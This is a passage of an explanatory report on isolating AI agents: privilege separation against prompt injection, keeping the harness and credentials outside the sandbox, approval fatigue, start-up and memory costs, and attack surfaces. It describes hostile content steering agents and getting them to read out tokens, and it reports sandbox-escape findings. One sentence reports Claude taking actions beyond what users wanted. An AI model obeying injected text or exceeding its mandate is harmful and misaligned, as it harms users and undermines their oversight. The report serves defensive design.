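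An ordinary program then carries out the plan. It treats each result as a fixed type of data, such as a number or a piece of text, and never puts it in a model's prompt, so no model can follow instructions hidden in it. ACE stopped all 1,054 attacks in the benchmark on which Wu and colleagues had based their own tests, as well as the new attacks that had worked against IsolateGPT.

The drawback of planning in advance is that the agent can't change its plan in response to what it finds. *Twin Agent* (2026), which proposes another way of separating agents' privileges, points out that this makes it less suitable for long tasks such as software engineering, where an agent has to look at the results of its work and try something else. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a failing test can't usually list the steps beforehand, because the error message determines what to do next.

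Other designs pass a little information back to the model that makes decisions. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes a system with two agents. One reads untrusted material but can't take important actions, and the other can act but receives only restricted types of data from the first, such as whole numbers and yes-or-no values. These values can't contain written instructions, but a malicious page could still cause a bad decision by supplying a false one.

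*AgentSys* (2026) isolates each tool call. Before the call, the main agent specifies the form of the answer, such as a list of names with a price for each. A temporary agent reads the tool's full output, fills in the form and returns only that to the main agent. The main agent can then choose its next step, so it doesn't need a complete plan at the start. This also keeps long, irrelevant output from filling up its context.

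Isolation protects less when a design lets more text pass between the isolated parts. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) splits an e-mail assistant into one agent that reads messages and another that can send them. The reading agent writes a summary with fixed fields for the sender, the subject, the main points and anything the user needs to do. A program checks the summary for suspicious patterns before the sending agent sees it. This is more flexible than passing only numbers, but some of the fields contain ordinary sentences, and an instruction phrased as a normal request might get past the check.

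Researchers have built working versions of both separate contexts and typed results. Wu and colleagues have released IsolateGPT's code and adapted it for LlamaIndex, a widely used framework for building agents. By May 2026, none of the four OpenClaw-style agents had adopted either technique as a general policy. There is little evidence on how isolation compares with other ways of limiting an agent. Rashidi counts five papers on isolation designs and six on detailed permission systems, and finds that researchers have almost never tested the two approaches on the same benchmark.

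Typed results work best when the user knows what kind of answer each tool should return. The office agent needs a number from each contract and a yes or no on whether each supplier is still trading, so a hostile supplier's page could do little more than make that yes or no wrong. A coding agent often has to read a long error message or an unfamiliar file in full before it knows which details matter. If its harness reduces the text to a few fixed fields, the agent may lose the detail it needs to fix the program.

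## The case for keeping the agent's control program outside the sandbox

A coding agent can run its code in isolation and still read whole error messages if the harness stays outside the sandbox, with the credentials and the session record, and uses the sandbox as a tool. The developer then needs only one boundary, between software that people wrote and tested and code that a model has just written.

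Writing for LangChain, which makes software for building agents, Chase calls this pattern "sandbox as tool" and the alternative "agent in sandbox". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the first pattern in Inspect, its software for testing models. According to AISI's *Sandboxing*, Inspect's main process handles each tool call, and only the work that the call requires, such as running a shell command, happens in the sandbox.

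### What went wrong in a single container

Anthropic's Managed Agents service, which runs agents for other companies, at first kept the harness, the session record and the model's code in one container. *Scaling Managed Agents*, published in April 2026 by three Anthropic engineers, explains why they abandoned this design. The single container was simple to build because the agent could edit files directly and nobody had to design connections between the parts, but when a container failed, the session was lost.

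Containers that stopped responding were also hard to repair. From outside, a bug in the harness looked the same as a dropped network message or a dead container. To tell which it was, an engineer had to open a shell inside the container, but the container often held a user's data, so in practice the team could hardly debug.

Another problem arose when customers wanted Claude to work on systems in their own private networks. The harness was designed to run in the same container as everything it needed, so these customers had to connect their network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

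The security problem was that the model's code ran beside the credentials. An attacker who could give Claude instructions only had to get it to read its environment. The attacker could then use the tokens found there to start new, unrestricted sessions.

### One command in Managed Agents

The new design has three separate parts: the harness, the sandbox and a session log, to which the harness adds every event. If the office agent ran on it, a program to add up the contracts would take this route:

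1. The harness reads the session log and sends the model its context. No container has to exist yet.
2. The model returns a tool call containing the program, and the harness records the call in the log.
3. The harness passes the call to the sandbox through a general function, execute(name, input) → string. If there is no container, the service builds one from a standard recipe.
4. The program runs in the container and produces a total.
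5. The total comes back as text. The harness records it and adds it to the model's context.

If the container dies mid-task, the harness treats the failure as an ordinary tool error and reports it to the model, which can request a retry in a new container. If the harness dies, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event.

The harness doesn't depend on what is on the other side of that function, so the sandbox can be almost anywhere. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes an option for customers to run sandboxes on their own infrastructure while the agent loop stays on Anthropic's. The customer's files and programs can then stay on its network, although the text of each result still has to go back to the loop.

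### The wait before the first response

The separation also made Claude start answering sooner. In the old design, every session had to wait for a container to start and copy in the project, even if the user only wanted to ask a question. Anthropic reports that the median time to the first token (the first fragment of the model's reply) fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th-percentile time, which only one session in twenty exceeds, fell by over 90%.

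These seconds are only an illustration, because Anthropic published the percentages without the underlying times. *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) repeats both percentages and attributes them to Anthropic's own testing. They compare Managed Agents with its earlier version, which started a container before doing anything else, so a whole-agent design that kept containers ready in advance might have had less to gain.

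A faster first response also doesn't mean the whole task finishes sooner, because an agent that runs code still needs a container and may have to wait for it later. By June, Anthropic was describing a service that prepares the container while the model is working, which would shorten that wait.

### Keeping credentials away from generated code

Anthropic considered giving the sandbox tokens with narrow permissions. The engineers objected that this relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and that the assumption gets weaker as models improve. They chose to keep the tokens out of the sandbox's reach, in three ways:

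- For a code repository, the service uses the access token to copy the project in and set up the connection when the sandbox starts. The agent can then fetch and upload changes without handling the token.
- For plug-ins that connect through MCP, the tokens stay in a vault, a separate store for credentials. A proxy collects the right token from the vault and makes the call to the outside service. The harness never sees the token either.
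- For command-line programs, the service uses placeholders, as Docker does. The developer can limit each real key to particular web addresses.

Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes the placeholder's limits. Some programs use their key to calculate a signature, and a signature calculated from a placeholder is wrong. Others exchange the key for a temporary session token, which arrives in the sandbox unprotected. Anthropic advises developers to make that exchange themselves and put the resulting token in the vault.

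Docker's placeholders can hide keys with the whole agent inside the sandbox, so hiding keys alone doesn't justify moving the harness out. A better reason, given in *Security boundaries in agentic architectures* (Ubl and Arora, 2026), is that a shared sandbox protects the surrounding systems from the agent but not the agent from its own generated code. With the harness outside, a tool can have permissions that the generated code lacks. If the office agent's e-mail tool ran beside the harness, the program that adds up the contracts would have no route to the mailbox. That program could still print text that misleads the model, so the e-mail tool needs limits of its own.

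Ubl and Arora recommend making such tools as narrow as possible. An agent that helps one customer should get a tool that can look up only that customer. If the model filled in the customer number itself, hidden instructions could change it. Both write for Vercel, which sells the sandboxes and servers this design needs, but the argument about permissions doesn't depend on whose products a developer uses.

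### How OpenAI and LangChain compare the options

OpenAI also separates the harness from compute in its Sandbox Agents. It says running the harness inside the sandbox "can be convenient for prototypes". But for finished products, OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) gives three reasons to separate them: security, surviving a container failure, and being able to use several sandboxes at once or none. The company tells developers to assume in their designs that attackers will attempt prompt injection and data theft.

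OpenAI is less strict than Anthropic about credentials. Its guide allows code in the sandbox to hold credentials with narrow permissions, such as downloading packages or reading from a particular file store. This is easier to set up and works with programs that can't use a placeholder, but any code in the sandbox can copy those credentials.

A new harness can learn from a session log what happened, but the log doesn't bring back the files in a dead container. According to its guide, OpenAI therefore saves the harness's state, such as the conversation and any pending approvals, separately from the sandbox's state. A later run can reconnect to an existing sandbox or start a new one from a saved copy of its files.

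Chase presents the choice as more even. Putting the agent in the sandbox closely matches how developers run agents on their own computers, and gives the agent direct access to its files. It suits an agent that depends on particular libraries or a complicated working environment. But the developer needs a way to communicate with the agent across the sandbox boundary, must rebuild the sandbox's image whenever the agent changes, and must wake the sandbox before the agent can respond.

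When the agent runs outside the sandbox and uses it as a tool, developers can update the agent immediately, keep its keys out of the sandbox, and switch to another sandbox supplier without changing the agent's main logic. A failed sandbox doesn't destroy the conversation. Chase also cites Tomas Beran of E2B, a sandbox supplier, who says that an agent can work in several sandboxes in parallel and that its owner pays for them only while code is running. The main drawback is the network delay on every command, which adds up when an agent runs many small ones. Sandboxes that keep their files and variables between commands reduce the number of network round trips.

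### Evidence on reliability

Cursor's experience supports part of Anthropic's account. Its cloud agents work in virtual machines, but the agent loop runs elsewhere. Ma reports in *What we’ve learned building cloud agents* that the early version often had only "one 9" of reliability, or about 90%, and that reliability rose above 99% after Cursor moved the loop to Temporal, a system that keeps long jobs running through machine failures. Temporal also handles retries and scheduling, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to separating the loop from the virtual machine.

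OpenHands went in the opposite direction. When its harness ran outside the container, either one could crash while the other kept running, which corrupted sessions. The new version runs the agent and its tools in one process by default, and developers who want isolation can put both in a container. Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) compared the two versions in *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK*, using 15 days in which both served users. The new version had 30.0 errors caused by OpenHands' own systems per 1,000 conversations, compared with 78.0 for the old one.

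Most of the old version's errors came from the connection between the two halves. Failed authentication caused 43.0 errors per 1,000 conversations, and sandboxes that weren't ready in time caused another 18.8. Neither error occurred in the new version, which has no such connection. The redesign changed much else, but this is still good evidence that a badly built split can reduce reliability more than it improves it. In one direct comparison using Claude Sonnet 4, both versions solved 68.0% of the problems in a standard programming benchmark.

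Browser Use, which runs agents that operate websites, also moved each whole agent into a sandbox, in this case a microVM. In *How We Built Secure, Scalable Agent Sandbox Infrastructure*, Cundric (2026) explains that the agent loop had shared a server with the company's public interface. Every update to the server killed the running agents, and an agent that used too much memory slowed down everyone else. Running the agent loop on a separate server could also have fixed these problems.

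In the system Cundric describes, the credentials and the full conversation stay outside the sandbox, in a service that every request to a model passes through. The agent sends only its new messages, and the service adds the earlier ones and the real key. Cundric calls the extra delay "noise" compared with the time that models take to respond.

All four companies keep a lasting record of the session. Anthropic, Cursor and Browser Use store it away from the machine that runs the model's code, and the new OpenHands writes each event to a log it can resume from. The case for protecting the record is therefore stronger than the reliability case for moving the harness.

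### A trusted program that reads untrusted output

When the harness runs outside the sandbox, it processes text from the sandbox on a trusted machine. An attacker could exploit a flaw in that processing to take control of the harness, which has far more authority than the sandbox. If the harness ran inside, an attacker who exploited the same flaw would remain confined to the sandbox.

*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes the harness as a "confused deputy", an old term for a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who shouldn't have it. The harness uses the same permissions whether it is acting on the user's instructions or on a web page or tool description it has just read.

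Coding tools have had flaws of this general kind. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three reported vulnerabilities in Claude Code in which the harness processed material from a project before the user had agreed to trust it. These flaws bypassed the request for trust, not a sandbox, and Anthropic changed Claude Code to wait for the user's answer before processing the material. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, the security company Pillar Security found that trusted programs outside the sandboxes of four coding tools acted on files written inside those sandboxes, and three vendors have issued patches.

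Ubl and Arora reply that developers can trust a harness as they trust any other server program, because people write it and test it before release. That is reasonable in principle, but making a harness trustworthy takes a lot of work. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) drew up a 30-item checklist and applied it to Crewroom, a harness that Joshi had built. Eleven items held, 14 failed and five went untested. This is one developer's strict assessment of one product, and an item failed if any tested part of it did. Even so, Crewroom failed the items on hiding login details from every tool and marking outside text as data, although Joshi had studied these problems closely.

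Managed Agents offers a second line of defence by keeping credentials out of the harness, so an attacker who compromises the harness can't steal them from it. The attacker could presumably still use them through the proxy during the session. Anthropic, OpenAI and Vercel all base their security arguments for the split on its design, and none of them gives results from attacks on the two arrangements.

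### What happens between tool calls

Lens' *Agent Execution Modes*, a guide to a product that offers both arrangements, raises a different objection. When the agent runs outside the sandbox, Lens controls and records its tool calls but can't monitor what the agent's process does between them. The guide sums up this mode as "Trust the agent, govern its tools". When the agent runs inside, the sandbox covers everything the process does.

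A defender of the split can answer that the model only produces text between tool calls, so any other activity comes from the harness's own code. How reassuring this is depends on who runs the harness. Anthropic runs the harness in Managed Agents and can inspect it. Lens provides sandboxes for agents such as Cursor and Claude Desktop, which other companies make and which run on users' laptops, so Lens has to take their behaviour on trust.

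The answer also fails if some tools run in the harness itself. Joshi notes that a harness's own file tools often do, so calls to them never reach the sandbox. Claude Cowork is an example. Anthropic moved its agent loop out of the virtual machine because any failure during the machine's startup made the whole product unusable, whereas a loop outside could still communicate with the user and help find the fault. The company judged that this had "minimal security impact" because the virtual machine still restricts the code that the agent runs.

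That judgement doesn't cover the file access and web fetches that now happen outside the virtual machine. Anthropic had considered it a strength of the original design that no process outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant the agent an exception.

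## What finer boundaries cost in broken tasks, time and memory

Anthropic moved Cowork's agent loop because start-up failures kept people from working, and practical problems like this often determine where a boundary goes. Finer boundaries usually cause more of these problems because they cut the steps of a task off from what earlier steps left behind. Fixing this either takes time and memory or restores the connection the boundary was meant to remove.

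### A fresh sandbox loses the work in progress

Suppose a coding agent moves into a project folder, sets a variable with the name of a test database, starts a local web server and then runs tests that depend on all three steps. If each command gets a fresh sandbox, the tests run in the wrong folder, without the variable, and try to connect to a server that stopped when its sandbox disappeared. The agent has every permission it needs, but each new sandbox starts without the results of the earlier commands.

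According to Strands Agents' *Sandbox*, each shell call in this toolkit for building agents starts in a fresh shell, so variables and the working directory don't carry over. Files do, because every tool's commands go to the same sandbox. Developers can work around the loss by sending the working directory and variables with each command. The file editor takes absolute paths, so it doesn't need the working directory.

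That workaround covers anything the harness can write down. A running server or a half-finished debugging session is harder to write down, and agents often use processes like these. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) published records in *TraceLab* of about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for their daily work. One of the three tools that Codex called most often only manages commands that earlier calls started, for example by waiting for them to finish or interrupting them. It accounted for about 61,000 (24%) of the 253,000 Codex calls with complete timings. If every call had run in a fresh sandbox, those calls would have had no process to manage.

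A harness can fix all of this by reusing the sandbox, as in the Kubernetes example, but then the calls are no longer isolated from one another. If one call installs a package and the next runs the tests, the tests need access to the installer's changes, and a compromise can spread through those same changes.

Some systems let the developer choose how finely to sandbox. Readie, a research system that runs agents' code in gVisor containers, normally creates a container for each request and destroys it afterwards. But if several requests carry the same session label, Readie sends them all to one container, where they share variables and loaded packages. This sharing is convenient, as Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *Readie*, but it also means one request can affect the next.

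### What breaks at each granularity

The table shows what happens to five common activities under each placement if nobody adds a workaround.

| Activity | Whole agent in one sandbox | One sandbox for each plug-in | Fresh sandbox for each call | Harness outside, code inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a package | Lasts for the session | Other plug-ins can't use it | Disappears after the call | Lasts as long as the sandbox |
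| Debugging a running program | Works | Works if one plug-in does all of it | Program stops after each command | Works |
| Keeping a server running | Works | Other plug-ins need a route to it | Server stops when the call ends | Tools beside the harness need a route to it |
| Passing files between tools | Tools share a folder | Harness must copy them | Harness must copy them in and out every time | Harness must copy them for tools on its side |
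| Using programs on the user's computer | Needs an opening in the boundary | Needs an opening for that plug-in | Needs an opening for that call | Works for tools beside the harness |

**Packages** would cause less trouble if the harness could install them all before the agent began. Sivaraman and colleagues checked whether that is possible in 6,833 recorded sessions from agent benchmarks, data science tasks and debugging. In 30.8% of them, the agent imported new packages after its first turn. One agent first classified the sentiment of product reviews, then needed different packages to plot the reviews and sort them by topic. It couldn't have listed those packages at the start, because agents choose each step after seeing the result of the last one.

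**Debugging** depends on the files on disk matching what running programs hold in memory. Some coding agents undo a failed attempt with Git, a program that keeps old versions of files. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox* that any running program then still has data in memory from files that no longer exist on the disk. Restoring the program without the files causes the opposite mismatch. A harness that moves work between sandboxes therefore has to move the files and running programs together, and copying the project folder isn't enough.

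**Files** are the easiest thing to pass across a boundary, but they still take work. A Readie container can't see the host's disk, so the developer has to load a file into memory and send its contents with the request. For the office agent, that means sending each contract to the program that adds up the values. This is manageable for ten contracts, but it would be a burden for a large software project that forty commands in a row have to read.

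Existing systems seem to set sandbox boundaries according to the need for shared state. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) describes how three kinds of agent use containers. Each coding request runs in its own container, with private files and processes, while a single container handles many web searches at once, and questions about documents share a container in the same way. A search leaves little behind that a later search needs, so a designer could isolate each search call without breaking anything.

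Coarse boundaries also break things, mostly when software has to work across the boundary. Cowork originally ran local plug-ins inside its virtual machine along with everything else. Anthropic found that updates to the virtual machine broke the software the plug-ins relied on, and that plug-ins that had to connect to a program on the user's computer, such as a database, couldn't work there at all. Companies' security teams also complained that the monitoring software on their employees' computers couldn't track activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic could offer them only logs to collect afterwards, not live monitoring.

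Even a light process sandbox can stop ordinary work when its rules don't match the user's computer. Fingon.iki.fi's *custom coding agent sandboxing with nono* describes a developer who keeps the Go programming language's stored files in unusual places and found that coding agents' default sandboxes interfered with building programs. The developer gave up on adjusting each agent's rules and put all the agents under one separate sandbox. In tests of *Sandlock*, Python, Node and two common build and test tools ran unmodified once the testers had granted access to temporary folders, which suggests that such problems are often small. Someone still had to grant that access, though, and a separate policy for every plug-in or call multiplies the places where a missing folder permission can stop a task.

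### Approval fatigue

When a sandbox blocks something that a task needs, the harness often asks the user for an exception. Claude Code at first asked before nearly every command or file change. According to Anthropic, users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Because of this approval fatigue, frequent requests can protect users less than they appear to.

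Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, from October 2025, reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use of Claude Code. Commands run without a prompt unless they try to reach outside the project folder or the approved network addresses. The figure counts prompts, not harmful actions, so it shows that the sandbox made Claude Code less tiresome to use. The safety benefit depends on people reading the remaining prompts more carefully, which Anthropic didn't measure.

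The reduction came from putting all the shell commands inside one fairly loose boundary. Narrower boundaries could easily reverse it. If each call had its own policy and only one call in ten needed an exception, a session of 200 calls would still interrupt the user 20 times. Policies loose enough to avoid most of these interruptions would lose much of the benefit of separating the calls.

The same dilemma appears in research that Rashidi surveys. The paper on YoloFS, a file system for agents, reviewed 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks and found that users often had to choose between unrestricted file access and constant requests for approval. It proposes keeping an agent's changes separate so that the user can inspect and correct them afterwards. Sandlock has a similar option, which holds back a command's changes to files until the harness keeps or discards them. A single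 review at the end replaces many requests for approval, but it can't recall an e-mail that the agent has already sent.

Another option is to have a second model approve or block actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a model, and calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. The model wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, but it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. That makes it a poor replacement for a sandbox that would have made those actions impossible, though a reasonable one for a user who approves everything.

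### How long a sandbox takes to start

Published start-up times are hard to compare because researchers use different machines and stop timing at different points. The four measurements below come from documented tests, but the differences between them are only approximate.

Process sandboxes start much faster than containers or microVMs. On the laptop-class processor where Sandlock added 5 milliseconds to a trivial command, the same command took roughly 260 milliseconds in Docker, about 44 times as long as in Sandlock. Sivaraman and colleagues restored 50 saved gVisor containers of different sizes on a server and found that each restore took a fixed 320 milliseconds, plus time for the packages inside. Dong and colleagues ran E2B, a sandbox service built on Firecracker, on their own server. Restoring a saved microVM took 425 milliseconds on average, 61% of which was spent waiting for the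 agent inside to respond.

*Sandlock* also has a comparison table that lists gVisor at about 200 milliseconds and Firecracker at about 100, which reverses their order, but these are round numbers and the paper reports no test that produced them. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system that gives every job its own Firecracker microVM, puts the boot time in the "low hundreds of milliseconds". It is probably safest to treat containers, gVisor and microVMs as taking about the same time to start, a few tenths of a second each.

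Some kinds of sandbox also slow code down while it runs. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for healthcare agents, reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20–40% to the time taken by sequential file reads. It describes both delays as minor compared with the model's response time, which is fair for an agent that looks up records. But a coding agent that builds a large program may read thousands of files in a single call, so the slower reads could matter more.

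A sandbox usually needs software inside it to be useful, and loading that software can take much longer than starting the sandbox. In one test, Sivaraman and colleagues started a container with three common Python packages on a machine that had no copy of its image. The container took 17.4 seconds to be ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the layer with the packages. Loading packages already on the disk was faster, but each of the three still took between 1.0 and 2.8 seconds, even when Python had prepared them in advance.

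Readie reduces this by saving containers after they have loaded their packages, so that a new container starts with the packages already in memory. Its start-up time for a request *r* from a saved container *c* is

*T*(*r*, *c*) = *t*₀ + *α* · *S*(*c*) + Σ *t*ₚ.

Here *t*₀ is the fixed 0.32 seconds, *S*(*c*) is the size of the saved container in megabytes, and *α* is 0.0031 seconds per megabyte. The sum adds up the loading time *t*ₚ of every package *p* that the request needs and the saved container lacks. A bigger saved container leaves fewer packages to load but takes longer to restore, and that time includes restoring parts the request will never use. A container with 100 megabytes of packages takes about 0.63 seconds to restore, which is worthwhile only if the request uses enough of those packages.

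Saving one container for every combination of packages in the tests would have taken 1,308 containers and 279 gigabytes. Readie used 15,299 earlier scripts to choose 33 containers, which fit into 15 gigabytes together with the packages on disk. The average start then took 0.77 seconds. For scripts from a different source, the average rose to 1.86 seconds because the saved containers matched those scripts less well.

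### An example with 200 calls

If an agent makes *N* calls and each call starts a fresh sandbox that takes *t* seconds to start, the delay is *N* × *t* seconds. Over 200 calls, a 5-millisecond start adds one second, a 150-millisecond start adds 30 seconds, and a one-second start adds 200 seconds.

A session with 200 tool calls is long but not extraordinary. The sessions in *TraceLab* had 101 calls on average, and one in ten had more than 176. The model took 11.5 seconds on average in each step of the agent loop and produced about 1.2 tool calls, so a session with 200 calls would need about 165 steps and 1,900 seconds (32 minutes) of model time. The table compares that time with the delay from each kind of start.

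| How each call gets its sandbox | Time for each start | Total for 200 calls | Share of the model's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (*Sandlock*) | 0.005 s | 1 s | 0.05% |
| Docker container (*Sandlock*) | 0.26 s | 53 s | 3% |
| gVisor, no packages loaded (Sivaraman and colleagues) | 0.32 s | 64 s | 3% |
| Firecracker microVM, restored by E2B (Dong and colleagues) | 0.42 s | 85 s | 4% |
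| gVisor, packages in memory from a saved container (Sivaraman and colleagues) | 0.77 s | 155 s | 8% |
| gVisor, packages loaded from disk (Sivaraman and colleagues) | 4.9 s | 970 s | 51% |
| gVisor, packages downloaded and installed (Sivaraman and colleagues) | 17.1 s | 3,430 s | 181% |

The strength of the boundary makes little difference to running time. Replacing a container with a microVM adds about half a minute to a session that takes more than half an hour, while reinstalling packages for every call instead of saving them adds nearly an hour. The last three rows come from data science scripts, which use unusually large packages, and a command that only lists the files in a folder would need none of them. Still, the slowest part of using a fresh sandbox is rebuilding what the last one contained, so the loss of state that breaks tasks also slows them down.

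These delays matter even less if the harness starts the next sandbox while the model is still working, as Managed Agents does. In *TraceLab*, the model worked for a median of 4.9 seconds per step, which is longer than any of the first five start times in the table. The harness can prepare an empty sandbox this way, but it has to predict which packages the next call will need.

Zhu and colleagues found that Codex calls already took an average of 1.11 seconds longer than the commands they ran. Over 200 calls that comes to 222 seconds, more than a microVM for every call would add. The median difference was only 0.13 seconds, but for one call in a hundred it was 10 seconds or more. The researchers suspect that these slow calls were waiting for approval. If so, a boundary that causes extra approval requests adds far more delay than one that is slow to start.

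How much a delay matters also depends on what else takes up the time, and studies disagree about that. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) attributes 71–98% of agents' running time to the model. In *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026), tools took 13–48%, depending on the harness and the tasks. The developers in *TraceLab* spent more time waiting for tools than for the model, mostly because of the 4% of calls that ran for over a minute, which took 85% of the tools' time. A half-second start-up delay is negligible in a call that long, but much more noticeable in the many calls that finish in under a second.

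*AgentCgroup* (2026) is a reason to be cautious about all the low percentages. In its 144 coding tasks, starting the container and the agent took 31–48% of the total time, about as much as the model did. Setting up a complete working environment took that long, which is the best argument in these figures for doing it once per task. The percentages in the table will also rise as models get faster. If the model answered five times as fast, the microVM's 85 seconds would add 22% to the model's time instead of 4%.

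Commercial products combine these choices in different ways. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), a comparison made for the security company Kudelski in November, covers nono, Docker Sandboxes, microsandbox and OpenShell. Docker Sandboxes and microsandbox both use microVMs. OpenShell, from NVIDIA, runs the agent in a sandbox and checks its outgoing requests against a policy. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) describes nono as a process sandbox that can optionally give each tool call its own limited authority and is based on Landlock, the Linux kernel feature that Sandlock also uses. Once nono has applied its limits to a process, they last until the process ends, so a server that turns out to need one more folder has to restart and loses whatever it was holding in memory.

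### Saving and restoring the sandbox

If rebuilding state is the main overhead, saving it faster should help. Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox for agents that try one solution, return to an earlier point and try another. They noticed that each step changed, on average, only 12.2% of the memory of the agent's process and about 0.005% of its files. Most existing tools copy far more than that each time they save state.

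DeltaBox saves only the changes, in four steps:

1. The agent finishes an action and sends its request to the model. Nothing in the sandbox is now changing.
2. DeltaBox makes the current layer of files read-only and puts an empty layer on top, which will hold all later changes.
3. It makes a frozen duplicate of the agent's process. The duplicate shares the original's memory, and the system copies a piece of that memory only when the running process changes it.
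4. To go back, DeltaBox switches to the old layers of files and starts a new process from the frozen one.

DeltaBox saves the sandbox in 10.83 milliseconds, all while the agent is waiting for the model, and restores it in 1.86 milliseconds. On the same programming tasks, E2B took 1,072 milliseconds to save and 425 to restore, and CubeSandbox, which also uses virtual machines, took 840 and 644. Restarting and repeating every earlier action took 14.2 seconds. In complete runs of the search, which saved and restored the sandbox about 26 times each, DeltaBox added 1–2% to the time for the model and its actions, while E2B added 64–86%.

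Part of this advantage comes from a coarser boundary. E2B and CubeSandbox restore a whole virtual machine, usually a separate one for each attempt at a solution. DeltaBox runs many attempts as separate processes inside a single virtual machine, where they share a kernel and a network connection, and it saves the project's files but not the rest of the disk. That is a sensible tradeoff for an agent comparing its own attempts at a bug fix. But DeltaBox's times are little help in estimating how much time separate virtual machines would add for plug-ins from different strangers.

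Even when restoring is fast, someone also has to decide which state to restore. At 1.86 milliseconds each, 200 restores would take less than half a second. But restoring the original state before every call has the same drawback as using a fresh sandbox, and restoring the latest state has the same drawback as reusing a sandbox.

A good compromise for some calls is to restore the sandbox afterwards, as DeltaBox already does for tests. It saves the sandbox, runs the tests, keeps the result and then restores the saved state, which removes the temporary files the tests leave behind. A harness could do the same for any call where only the text output matters, such as opening a suspicious document. This wouldn't work for installing a package, because the change to the sandbox has to last. Restoring the sandbox also can't undo effects outside it, such as a sent e-mail or a change to an outside database.

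### Memory

Long-lived sandboxes avoid repeated starts but use memory while idle. In the *TraceLab* sessions, tools ran for only 4.8% of the time, and 92.3% was spent waiting for the user. Some people had left sessions open for days. When Zhu and colleagues capped each pause at an hour, tools still ran for just 21.2% of the time. A sandbox that lasts for the whole session is therefore idle for most of it, and an agent with a separate sandbox for each plug-in has several idle at once.

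Docker's cloud sandboxes get 4 GiB of memory each by default, so giving each of the office agent's four tools its own sandbox could take up to 16 GiB. A search tool would need only a small fraction of its 4 GiB, and a careful designer would give it less. But somebody has to estimate the right amount for each plug-in, and a plug-in will crash if the estimate is too low.

Memory shortages become serious when many agents run on one machine. *TenonAgent* (2026) tested ways of running agents in Firecracker microVMs on hosts with 8, 12 or 16 GB of memory. A simple approach that didn't ration memory succeeded in only 20–70% of attempts, because the machines ran out. The TenonAgent system controls which agents may stay in memory and which may run at a given moment. It stayed within the memory limits, but some agents have to wait.

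Virtual machines can also hold memory that they aren't using. *ParaCell* (2026) measured how much more memory the host had set aside than the programs inside were using. With HyperAlloc, an existing way of managing virtual machines' memory, the excess averaged 35.8% in one set of agent tasks and 15.9% in another. ParaCell's own method brought both below 1%, which suggests the waste comes from how the host hands out memory rather than from virtual machines themselves.

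Saved states also take up memory. DeltaBox's frozen processes are small at first, but each keeps old data in memory as the agent continues, and without any limit, memory use grew 4.7 times within 28 saves. DeltaBox can keep memory use nearly flat by deleting states that the search will never return to and by not saving after read-only commands, which accounted for 77% of the saves in one test. If the agent later returns to a point that wasn't saved, DeltaBox has to rerun the skipped commands, which takes extra time.

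### A precedent in the browser

Web browsers have already moved to finer boundaries. Chrome once separated web pages roughly by tab, so a page and an embedded advertisement from another site could share a process and its memory. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Google moved the boundary from the tab to the site. The extra processes increased Chrome's memory use by about a tenth. Features such as printing and searching for text within a page needed new code because they had been written for pages held in one process.

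Google also chose a coarser boundary than the one in the web's security rules, which treat two addresses within one site, such as its mail and its calendar, as separate. Some sites relied on an old feature that let pages at such addresses change each other directly, and putting those pages in different processes would have broken it. Chrome's engineers at least had established rules for what one page could do to another, and could measure how many pages a new boundary would break. Agents' tools have no such rules yet, so a designer who puts each tool in its own sandbox has to work out what the tools need to share.

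## What each boundary leaves exposed to attack

Tools in separate sandboxes still share whatever enforces those sandboxes. If the host's kernel enforces them, one kernel flaw can open every sandbox, however carefully the designer has divided the permissions. A sandbox's attack surface, the set of points where code inside can act on something outside, depends mainly on the kind of sandbox. Finer boundaries add more such points because the separated parts have to exchange data.

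### What code inside can act on

Process sandboxes and containers both leave the host's kernel exposed. In a process sandbox, the same kernel enforces the sandbox's rules and carries out every request they allow.

A container shares the kernel's network software, file caches and memory management with everything else on the machine. A flaw in how the kernel reads a network packet therefore affects every container on that machine (shayon.dev).

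To escape gVisor, an attacker must exploit a flaw in gVisor itself and then get out through the few requests it may make to the host. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) describes gVisor's isolation as weaker than full virtualization because gVisor can't simulate every system call and leaves some to the host.

Code in a virtual machine can attack the machine's own kernel, but taking over that kernel doesn't give it control of the host. To reach the host, it needs a flaw in the hypervisor or in the program that simulates the hardware. Each simulated device processes data supplied by the code inside, so a bug in any of them could be exploitable. A microVM has fewer simulated devices, and *Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (2020) put Firecracker at about 50,000 lines of code, a tiny fraction of the Linux kernel's size.

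In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) measured some of these differences. They installed five products on one Linux server with default settings, ran a short data-processing script 100 times in each, and recorded which system calls each sandbox's software made to the host. They also made 28 checks for host details that code inside the sandbox could read, such as the processor model or disk serial numbers.

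| Product | Kind of sandbox | Different host system calls in the test | Most that its filter allows | Host details visible inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis | MicroVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 8 | Not known | 1 |
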